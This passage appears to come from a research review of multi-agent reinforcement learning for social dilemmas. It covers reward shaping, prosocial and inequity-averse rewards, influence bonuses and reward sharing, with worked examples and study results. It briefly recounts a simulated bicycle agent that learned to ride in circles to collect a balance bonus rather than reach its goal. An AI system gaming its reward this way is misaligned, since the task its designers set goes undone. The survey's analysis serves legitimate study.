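The researchers then told agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key, but this didn't help. Telling agents which action they had just taken helped only with the plain policy-gradient method. Combined with memory, this information let an agent connect the collective reward with having dropped the key earlier. The other methods, including PPO, still failed, and the researchers don't fully explain why PPO did.

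The successful agents did well at some points in training and badly at others. Malenfant and Richards trace this to the collective reward, whose value to one agent depends on what its partner will do, while the partner's policy keeps changing. They derive a correction term for the learning gradient that estimates how one agent's expected collective reward changes as both policies change. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy, because both agents should end up with the same one.

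With longer training, the plain policy-gradient agents also reached a fairly high success rate. The correction mainly made success more consistent, and self-correction did so most. LOLA, an earlier method that accounts for the partner's learning, reached a similar median success rate but was less stable. Unlike LOLA, self-correction requires information about which part of the reward is collective. The correction's derivation relies on strong assumptions, including that the episode succeeded, so the experiments are better evidence for the correction than the derivation is.

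A spared apple in Harvest is also a hidden gift, since the agent that later eats the regrowth may never know who left it. Yet agents with a common reward learned to spare apples in SocialJax. A likely reason is that each spared apple adds a little to the team's total reward. In the key task, by contrast, leaving the key for a partner adds nothing unless the partner has already learned to find the key and open its door.

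### Does a shared reward assume the dilemma away?

A shared team reward removes the conflict between the players' interests. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players earn 6 in total if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. If each player receives the total, cooperating adds 2 to both players' rewards whatever the other does, so neither gains by defecting. High scores with a common reward are therefore evidence that agents can learn to coordinate, but not that they can cooperate when their interests conflict.

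Shared rewards still make sense when one organisation runs all the agents. A company with a fleet of warehouse robots cares about the fleet's output, and individual rewards would create a conflict between the robots that didn't exist before. Shared rewards are also a useful control in experiments, as in SocialJax.

The objection is much stronger when the agents have different owners. Suppose nine owners each have one agent in the field where n harvesters earn 10 − n each. The best total, 25, requires five agents to harvest and four to stay out. If one of those four starts harvesting, its difference reward is −1, but its owner earns 4 instead of nothing. The owner can choose which reward to train the agent on, and has an obvious reason to choose the agent's actual earnings over the difference reward.

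Every owner could still gain from an agreement. Each owner gets 1 if all nine agents harvest, but about 2.8 if only five harvest and the owners split the total of 25 equally. But the owners would need a way to share the earnings and a way to keep a sixth agent out of the field, and a training method for agents with a common goal provides neither.

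## Can bonus rewards speed up learning without changing the agents' incentives?

An owner who will train an agent only on its own rewards may still accept a bonus that helps it learn faster. Reward shaping adds such bonuses, usually for progress towards a reward that comes much later. In Harvest, for example, a designer might give an agent a small bonus for each step it spends near a healthy patch of apples.

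An agent given a bonus may learn to collect it and neglect the task. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. The agent got a bonus for every step it stayed balanced, and it learned to ride in circles instead of going to the destination.

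### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much, so riding in circles gains next to nothing. Over an endless run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

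[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't affect the state it starts in, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy look best in some environments.

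Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the bonus changes the return of each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so the agent's best response doesn't change. The game therefore keeps the same Nash equilibria, however many agents receive a bonus. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that the converse also holds for games, and let each player have its own potential.

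In tasks that end, the final state must also have a potential of 0. Otherwise, if an episode stops after T steps, the sum also contains γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where the agent finishes. At γ = 0.99 this term is negligible after 1,000 steps, but at γ = 1 it counts in full and rewards agents for ending in a state with high potential. Devlin and colleagues ensure that the final potential is 0 by adding a last step that takes the remaining potential back from the agent.

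### Steering learners between equilibria

A bonus of this kind can't solve a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The game starts in one state and ends after one move, so the bonus is −Φ(start) whatever the players do. If Φ(start) is 2, the payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4 become 1, −1, −2 and 2. Against either move, defecting still earns one point more than cooperating, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

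When a game has several equilibria, however, the bonus can affect which one the agents reach, because the potential acts as an initial belief and influences what each agent tries first. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner that receives the bonus behaves just like one that receives no bonus but starts with its estimates for every action in state s raised by Φ(s).

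In a Stag Hunt on a map, two hunters first walk to the stag or to a hare. Hunting the stag together gives the highest reward, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. If places near the stag have a high potential, both hunters tend to go there early in training, before their estimates include the later loss of the bonus. Once both are there, neither gains by leaving. With the payoffs of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the same potential might draw both players into cooperating for a while, but each would then find that defecting earns 4 instead of 3.

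The Q-learners described earlier also had to start out optimistic about cooperating to escape mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A high enough potential could create that optimism. In a 2008 experiment that Devlin and Kudenko cite, an agent with this kind of bonus led a partner without one to a better joint result in the repeated game.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the effect in a small coordination game. One of two agents first chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. The researchers trained Q-learners 100 times with each kind of bonus.

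| Bonus | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best equilibrium, worth 10, 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | The best equilibrium 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe equilibrium, worth 9 |
| Ordinary bonus for mismatching | To mismatch, which pays −10 |

The bad potential lowered the agents' score by one point but couldn't make them mismatch, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. The ordinary bonus could make them mismatch because it changed the equilibria. Agents with the bad potential settled down after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without a bonus, so fast learning doesn't show that a potential is good.

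### Can a potential stand in for patience?

So far, the learner and the bonus have used the same discount factor. If a myopic learner, whose own discount factor is 0, receives a bonus calculated with γ = 0.99, it picks the action with the highest value of

r + γΦ(s′)

A myopic agent can ignore the −Φ(s) term in the bonus because it is the same for every action. If Φ(s′) equals the best return the agent could get from the next state on, the immediate reward plus the rest of the bonus equals the action's full long-term value. The myopic agent then makes the same choices as a perfectly patient one.

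In the earlier example, a lone agent chooses between one apple now and three apples 20 steps later. Without a bonus, a myopic agent compares 1 with 0 and eats the apple now. With a bonus based on an accurate potential, it compares 1 with 3 × 0.99²⁰, or about 2.45, and waits.

The guarantee that incentives stay the same no longer applies. If the learner discounts by β and the bonus uses γ, the bonuses add up to

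−Φ(s₀) + (γ − β)[Φ(s₁) + βΦ(s₂) + β²Φ(s₃) + …]

When β equals γ, the second part vanishes, which gives the original theorem. When β is smaller, the second part remains and depends on which states the agent visits. A potential can make a myopic agent act patiently only because this remainder changes what the agent gains from its actions. If the designer restored the theorem's guarantee by setting γ to 0 in the bonus too, the bonus would be −Φ(s) for every action, so the agent would eat the apple.

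Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a training method. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the learner's discount factor is λγ and its reward is r + (1−λ)γh(s′), where h is a guess at the long-term value of each state. At λ = 0 the learner is myopic and relies entirely on h for long-term value, while at λ = 1 it faces the original problem. Training starts with a low λ and raises it, so the learner relies less on the guess as it gains experience.

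The guess has to rank states sensibly, but it doesn't have to be exact. In one example, an agent moves along a row of ten squares, and the best policy at γ = 0.9 always moves right. Halving the discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. Using the values of a policy that moves at random as the guess corrects this, even though that policy performs badly, because its values rise and fall in the same places as the true ones. Using the short-sighted policy's values doesn't help at λ = 0.5, because they contain the same mistake.

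Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots. In one task, an arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 for every step until it did. A standard learner struggled, with or without an ordinary potential-based bonus, while the new method reached the best performance much faster. An ordinary bonus doesn't shorten the learner's horizon, so the learner still has to work out distant consequences by itself. Among the other four tasks, the new method's gain was small on one, and it may have settled on a worse policy on another.

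### Whose future does the potential count?

In a commons, "the long-term value of a state" can mean its value to the group or to one agent. In the earlier example with five harvesters, the regrowth is worth about 2.45 to the group but only 0.49 to each agent. The table compares these values with the reward of 1 that an agent gets for eating the apple now, assuming the others leave it alone.

| Learner's own discount factor | No bonus | Potential counts the agent's own share | Potential counts the group's apples |
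|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eats (0 < 1) | Eats (0.49 < 1) | Waits (2.45 > 1) |
| 0.99 | Eats (0.49 < 1) | Eats | Eats |

A potential that counts only the agent's own share of the apples makes the myopic agent act patiently, but patience isn't enough to make it hold back here. A potential that counts everyone's apples does make it hold back, because it then acts as if the whole regrowth were its own. An agent that is already patient eats in every case, because its bonuses cancel.

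A designer could cause this restraint by accident. An agent that trains alone in the orchard learns that a spared apple is worth 2.45, because it gets all the regrowth. If the designer then uses those values as the potential for myopic agents in a crowded orchard, those agents will hold back even though each would earn more by eating. Under Cheng and colleagues' schedule, the restraint would end as λ rose to 1, because each agent would go back to optimising its own return and learn to eat the apple.

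Even a potential meant to measure only an agent's own prospects becomes outdated as the other agents learn, since an apple left unpicked is worth less to the agent when its neighbours become greedier. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) therefore studies potentials that change during training. The equilibria stay the same if the agent calculates a state's potential on entering the state and reuses that value on leaving. Otherwise, the potential added on entry no longer matches the potential subtracted on exit.

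Modern training software makes it harder to meet such conditions. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods whose bonuses adapt during training, and examines when the guarantees still hold with features such as stored experience and rescaled rewards. How quickly a bonus can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question.

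### Potentials in teams

When agents share a goal, a potential can add information that credit assignment alone doesn't provide. Devlin and colleagues combined potentials with difference rewards, which measure each agent's effect on the group's result. In their main test, 100 agents choose among five sections of a beach. A section with x agents adds x·e^(−x/7) to the group's total, and this contribution is highest at x = 7. Spreading the agents evenly gives a total of about 5.7. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of about 10.3.

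With one move per episode, agents with both kinds of reward settled on a good arrangement 23.8 times faster than agents with difference rewards alone. But much of the speed-up came from the designers' knowledge, because the potential assigned each agent to a section and nearly described the solution. In another task, four agents had to spread out over a large grid to observe several sites. The potential in this task only encouraged them to leave the centre, but it still raised performance by 196 percent over difference rewards alone.

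Devlin and colleagues also propose using the result the group would have had without the agent as a potential, which requires no expert knowledge. Adding this potential to the team reward keeps the original equilibria, and it worked better than the team reward alone in both tasks. It was less effective than the combined method with a hand-made potential.

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler potential. Two or four agents have to visit numbered tokens in locked rooms, often by holding doors open for one another, and the team is rewarded only when every agent has finished its list. An agent's potential is 1 once its own list is complete and 0 before. It therefore gets a bonus of γ for finishing and then loses 1−γ at each step while it waits for the others, so it has no reason to abandon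 them. No version of the method escaped poor solutions without this bonus. With it, the better versions completed about 92 percent of simple tasks with two agents in one layout and 75 percent with four in a similar one.

### Bonuses that agents learn or language models write

Choosing a potential takes knowledge of the task, so researchers have tried to design bonuses automatically. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) gave each of three agents its own small neural network, which learned a bonus from what that agent could see. The agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding.

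| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent learners with learned bonuses | −24.20 | 0.89 |
| Central training with full information | 1.92 | 0.27 |

The learned bonuses didn't help. Akella attributes this to partners that keep changing, the difficulty of assigning credit and the mismatch between individual and team goals. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for a "fundamental" limit, since it covers one task, one design and three training runs per method. The last column is also strange, because agents that cover fewer landmarks should have trouble scoring so much higher on a task that rewards closeness to landmarks. Akella suggests that they learned complementary positions, but the size of the score gap is still hard to trust.

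Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write the bonuses as short programs. Two agents cook and deliver soup in the video game Overcooked, and the team earns 20 points per delivery and nothing for the steps in between. The model wrote four programs, the researchers trained new agents with each, and the model used the results to write four more. The researchers ranked the programs by the original score, without the bonuses, so a program couldn't rank higher just by giving out easy points.

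| Kitchen | Deliveries with the original reward | Deliveries with the best second-round program |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 19.05 |

The gains were largest in the two kitchens where agents without a bonus rarely delivered anything. The paper describes the increase in Coordination Ring as nearly twelvefold, which matches the rise in the team's score from 13 to 153, while deliveries rose by a factor of 51. The comparison shows that frequent bonuses help when the real reward is rare. It does not show that a language model designs them better than a person, because the study includes no hand-written bonuses.

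The programs don't have to take the potential-based form, so they can change the game's equilibria. The risk is small in Overcooked, because both agents want the same deliveries and the researchers check the real score. In Harvest, a search that kept whichever bonus most increased the group's harvest would probably favour bonuses that make restraint worthwhile for each agent. Those bonuses would change the agents' incentives, and an owner who cared only about their own agent's apples would have reason to remove the bonus.

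## What happens when agents are rewarded for caring about one another's results?

A designer who controls the agents can also change their incentives by making each agent's reward depend partly on what the others earn. In the extreme case, every agent receives the group's total reward. In milder versions, an agent keeps its own reward but also gains when others do well, or loses when the results are unequal.

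### Adding a partner's reward

The simplest version comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. Each agent trains on a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's:

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward

At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 0.5 it values both rewards equally.

In the Stag Hunt used earlier, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A selfish agent should hunt the stag only if it thinks its partner is at least 50 percent likely to join. An agent with w = 0.5 values hunting the stag alone at 1.5, the average of 0 and 3, which is more than the 1 it gets if neither hunts it. Hunting the stag is therefore its best choice whatever its partner does, as it is for any w above 1/3. A selfish partner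 that keeps meeting such an agent learns to hunt the stag too, because 4 is more than 3.

Making one agent prosocial can raise that agent's own earnings. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove this for a general class of Stag Hunts, and in their two-player simulations one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Larger groups were harder to coordinate. When five agents formed a star, with one agent connected to all the others, a prosocial agent at the centre made a large difference. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a game where the member who made the least effort determined the whole group's result, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

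A Prisoner's Dilemma is more dangerous for a prosocial agent. With payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 4, an agent with w = 0.5 always cooperates, because cooperating is worth 3 to it and defecting 2 if its partner cooperates, and cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1 if its partner defects. A selfish partner learns to defect and gets 4 every round, while the prosocial agent earns 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn about this exploitation. They also point out that a partner's rewards can add noise and slow learning, as team rewards do.

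### How much of its reward can an agent keep?

The exploitation disappears if both agents share their rewards. Suppose each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. The table shows an agent's total reward after the exchange.

| Fraction kept (s) | Both cooperate | Defects against a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
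| 0.9 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, an agent receives 3 for cooperating and 4s for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4s. Against a defector, it receives 4(1−s) for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when 4(1−s) ≥ 1. Both conditions simplify to s ≤ 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the agent is indifferent, and below that cooperating is strictly better whatever the other agent does.

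*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest proportion of their rewards that agents can keep while the best outcome for the group is still in each agent's own interest. A low level means that the dilemma is severe, because agents have to share much of their rewards before cooperating is in their own interest.

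The same calculation applies to the earlier choice between one apple now and three apples 20 steps later, split among five harvesters. An agent that eats the apple now keeps a fraction s of its value. If it waits, each agent's share of the later apples is worth 0.49 at γ = 0.99, and sharing rewards doesn't change this because the agents exchange equal amounts. Waiting is therefore better when s is below 0.49. But at γ = 0.9, the three later apples are worth only about 0.36 of an apple now to the whole group, so even agents that pool all their rewards should eat the apple now.

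Nobody can work out the limit by hand in a grid game, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, by the same researchers, estimates it by training agents. They first trained PPO agents on their own rewards, adding players one at a time. In Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, while groups of five to seven stripped the map. They then started from these selfish policies and gradually lowered s until the group performed close to its best.

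For seven agents, the self-interest level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. In Harvest, the group's total rose sharply, from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. Since each agent splits what it gives away among six others, an agent at 0.29 still values its own apple about 2.5 times as much as anyone else's. In one Cleanup run, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others picked.

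These estimates come from five training runs per setting, and they describe how much sharing agents need to unlearn selfish habits. Agents that had trained alone, and so had no such habits, also learned to cooperate at slightly higher values of s. Even the cooperative Harvest groups collected less than a single agent could on the same map. All seven agents would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way and shared what the seventh picked. Sharing had fixed their incentives, but they still hadn't learned to coordinate well.

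In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, green mushrooms give the eater less than red ones, but eating them makes more green ones grow, and everyone shares the reward from those. Even a selfish agent should therefore eat them, so the game is not a dilemma by the paper's definition. PPO agents placed directly in a group of five didn't learn to do this because the benefit arrived many steps later, but they did learn when the researchers added players gradually. Low scores came from a failure to learn about delayed rewards, and sharing rewards didn't help.

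Guo and colleagues tested partial reward sharing in SocialJax. The column headings give the weight of another agent's reward relative to the agent's own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (a common reward).

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
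| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Cleanup, partial sharing did much better than a common reward, probably because an agent that keeps some of its own reward can more easily tell which of its actions were useful. The best weight was 0.5, which matches the weight implied by a self-interest level of 0.25 for seven agents. The two studies' results match less well on Harvest, where a self-interest level of 0.29 implies a weight of 0.4, but Guo and colleagues' agents did best with a full common reward. The studies used different maps and training procedures, so a game's self-interest level probably depends on such details.

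### Guilt and envy

People often care about how their results compare with other people's, as well as about the results themselves. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled this in 1999 as inequity aversion, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents. At each step, agent i trains on

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the other agents. The first penalty applies when others are ahead, and the researchers loosely call it envy. The second applies when the agent itself is ahead, and they call it guilt. The weights α and β set how strong each one is.

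The penalties compare smoothed rewards, e, instead of the rewards at the present step. Agents rarely eat at the same moment, so without smoothing an agent would look rich for one step after each apple and then equal again. Each agent's smoothed reward is a fading total of what it has earned:

e(now) = γλ × e(one step ago) + r(now)

The number λ controls how quickly the total fades. If γλ is 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts as about 0.35.

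Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a smoothed reward of 6 and the other four have 2. At these weights, envy subtracts 5 points per step from each of the four, and guilt subtracts 0.2 from the leader. Both penalties continue for as long as the gap lasts.

The experiments used groups of five with the fining beam described earlier. Guilt and envy worked in different games:

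| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Much more cooperation, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning | A small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | A large improvement, even with one envious agent |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, which makes apples grow for the others. Agents learn this quickly by trial and error. Envy gives agents a reason to fine whoever is ahead, but being fined in the apple field doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

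Harvest requires agents to hold back, but guilt is a poor signal of when they should. Whether an agent is ahead depends on where the apples happen to lie, and has little to do with whether it has just eaten the last one in a patch. Envy works better because greedy agents pull ahead, and an envious agent can fine them to erase their lead. The fine penalizes overharvesting where and when it happens.

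Both solutions have drawbacks. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, and they solved Cleanup only when most of the group was guilty. A single envious agent can police Harvest, but each successful fine takes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples. The agents ate many more apples than selfish agents did, but lost much of the gain to fines.

### What happened when the penalty came late

Inequity aversion could help by making defection less rewarding overall and by penalizing it sooner. Without inequity aversion, an agent that strips a patch in Harvest loses only the apples that would have grown there later, and it has to learn that its own overharvesting caused the loss. With it, a guilt penalty begins as soon as the agent earns more than the others.

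Hughes and colleagues tested whether the timing mattered by delaying the same penalties. The benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest.

A moderately delayed penalty should still make defection less profitable for a patient agent. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 50 steps late keeps 61 percent of its weight. But a learning agent also has to connect the penalty with the action that caused it, and a late penalty may arrive while the agent is doing something harmless. Late envy causes a further problem in Harvest, because agents then impose fines long after the overharvesting that provoked them.

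The test therefore suggests that penalizing defection immediately was part of the remedy. It doesn't show that timing alone would be enough, because the immediate penalties also changed how much reward the agents got from defecting. Still, the result complicates the idea that short-horizon rewards are the problem, because the penalty that helped these agents was itself an immediate reward signal. It worked by standing in for a later loss that the agents predicted poorly.

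### Agents that prefer a particular split

Another approach gives each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, take the idea of social value orientation from psychology and express the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it earns the same as the others, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual angle, which is calculated from smoothed rewards. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, and one with a target of 90° is altruistic.

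The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode of Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. An equality of 1 means everyone earns the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
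|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents rewarded for an even split did little better than selfish ones. The incentive for evenness depends only on the ratio of the agents' rewards, so it is the same whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 10. It gives them no extra reason to increase the total.

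Populations of altruists earned far more but shared it very unevenly. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to eat them, so a few specialised in collecting the rewards while most did the work that helped the group. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports similar inequality when the other agents' rewards were added to each agent's own. In Cleanup, whenever a group trained this way earned more than 20 points, at least one agent earned nothing or lost points.

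McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations learn better policies. In Cleanup, the mixed population with an average of 75° combined high rewards with high equality, but the researchers trained no uniform population at 75°, so its success could come from the average as much as from the mixture. At 45°, where the table allows a direct comparison, mixing made little difference to the total reward. There is some further evidence for diversity in HarvestPatch, where the more altruistic populations had slightly higher median rewards when their targets were more varied.

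The preferences did affect behaviour in sensible ways. In a mixed population, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept farther away from other harvesters. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and went to the river even while apples were still in view.

Too much altruism can also lower rewards. When Guo and colleagues gave all agents the same target, total reward in Cleanup rose from almost nothing at 0° to 1,411 at 90°, more than with a common reward. On the open Harvest map, however, altruists earned only 255, compared with 420 for agents with a common reward. The altruists left so many apples for one another that a lot went uneaten.

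### Rewarding influence

All the methods described so far require agents to know one another's rewards. That is easy in a simulation, but a company's robot usually can't see a competitor's profits. The method in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* is meant for agents that can't observe these rewards. Jaques and colleagues avoid the problem by using only actions, giving agents a bonus for affecting what other agents do.

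The bonus works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and a model gives the probabilities of a neighbour's next actions.
2. The agent considers other actions it could have taken and works out how the neighbour would probably have responded to each.
3. It averages those responses, which shows how the neighbour would behave on average, without knowing what the agent did.
4. The bonus is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

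For example, suppose a neighbour turns left with probability 0.9 after the agent's action, but 0.5 on average. The bonus is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the agent's action made no difference, the bonus would be 0.

In the basic version, the agent reads these probabilities from its neighbours' policies. In a second version, agents send messages and get the bonus when a message changes what a listener does. In a third, each agent learns to predict what the others will do from their past actions, so the agents can train independently. The table compares the total rewards of groups of five.

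| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the selfish agents, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The scores for inequity aversion come from the earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gaps. The researchers also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had very high totals because the orchard survived more easily with one fewer harvester.

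An agent can influence others by getting in their way, so it isn't obvious why influence should lead to cooperation. In one Cleanup run, the influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so its neighbours could tell from its movements that apples had appeared where they couldn't see them. The neighbours responded because this information was useful, and the agent earned its bonus.

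Jaques and colleagues accept that the basic bonus could also reward harmful influence. Rewarding influence through messages should be safer, because a listener trained only on its own game reward has no reason to keep responding to messages that don't help it. In support of this, agents influenced more often by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The argument depends on repeated contact, because an agent that meets a stranger once could mislead it without losing any future influence.

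### Combining altruism and fairness

The altruists' problem was that a few agents ended up with most of the rewards. Wei and colleagues try to prevent this by combining concern for others with a preference for equality. With two agents whose returns are both positive, each trains on

(a × own returnᵖ + (1 − a) × partner's returnᵖ)^(1/p)

The weight a sets how selfish the agent is. At p = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of p penalise inequality more.

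The Cleanup experiments used a = 0.3 and p = 0.2. Suppose an agent can split 100 points equally with its partner or give the partner all of them. With an ordinary average, an agent with a = 0.3 values the equal split at 50 and the gift at 70, so it would rather give everything away. At p = 0.2, the equal split is still worth 50 but the gift is worth only about 17, so the agent prefers the equal split. The formula uses expected future returns, whereas inequity aversion compares what agents have already earned.

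The main comparisons used two agents. In Cleanup, the researchers made the task harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. The table shows the group's total reward per step.

| Training reward | Cleanup: reward | Cleanup: runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Team average | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
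| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

Agents trained on the team average always settled into the same roles, with one cleaning and the other eating. Agents with the combined preference usually shared the cleaning and earned 72 percent more. When the beam always worked, the advantage was smaller. Both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the combined preference, compared with 3 of 10 with inequity aversion.

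The Harvest result is weaker evidence because it comes from a single random seed. Inequity aversion did worse there than selfishness, although it had worked well for Hughes and colleagues, whose groups had five agents and owed much of their success to fines. In a separate five-agent Harvest test, Wei and colleagues found that even a very strong preference for fairness didn't fully stop overharvesting.

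It is also hard to rank the method against the others, because Wei and colleagues didn't test it against social value orientation or influence rewards, and totals for two agents can't be compared with the five-agent scores above. The method still requires agents to see one another's rewards. Its agents also rarely punish free riders, so selfish agents could exploit them.

### Who would choose to care?

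In all these methods, the designer has to choose the weights, and the best ones depend on the game. Hughes and colleagues tried many values of α and β, and a designer who picked envy for Cleanup or guilt for Harvest would have gained little. For each game, McKee and colleagues chose the preference strength that gave uniform groups of altruists the highest total. Wei and colleagues used p = 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. Agents trained this way act on individual rewards, but the designer has already used the group's results to choose those rewards.

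Agents may also differ in what they can do. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) examines inequity aversion and social value orientation in games where agents' positions are unequal. Both methods compare what agents earn, so in a game about collecting apples, an agent that starts closer to the apples may be penalized for earning more, even though its advantage comes from its starting position rather than greed.

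When agents have different owners, it is harder to explain why any owner would let its agent value the others' rewards. Willis and colleagues object that such methods often don't explain where the additional rewards come from, and that it may not be rational for self-interested agents to adopt these preferences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two agents that value each other's rewards equally earn 3 each. If one owner retrains its agent to be selfish, that agent earns 4 and the other earns 0.

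Reward exchange is different because the agents actually hand over part of what they earn. At s = 0.7, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 but must give away 1.2, leaving it with less than the 3 it would have had by cooperating. As long as its owner can't back out of the exchange, they have no reason to train it to defect.

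## Can agents pay, fine or bind one another into cooperating?

Reward exchange makes every agent give others a fixed share of its reward. An agent could instead choose when to transfer reward, and do so only for behaviour that helps it. The helper can then receive the reward as soon as it acts, long before the other agent benefits.

### Paying an impatient agent to wait

In the earlier example with five harvesters, a patient agent's share of the later apples is worth only 0.49, so whoever finds the first apple eats it and gets 1. Now suppose the other four each pay the finder 0.3 to leave it. The finder gets 1.2 at once, so even a completely myopic agent should leave the apple. The payers still have to value the future, because each gives up 0.3 now for a share of the later apples that is worth 0.49 to a patient agent.

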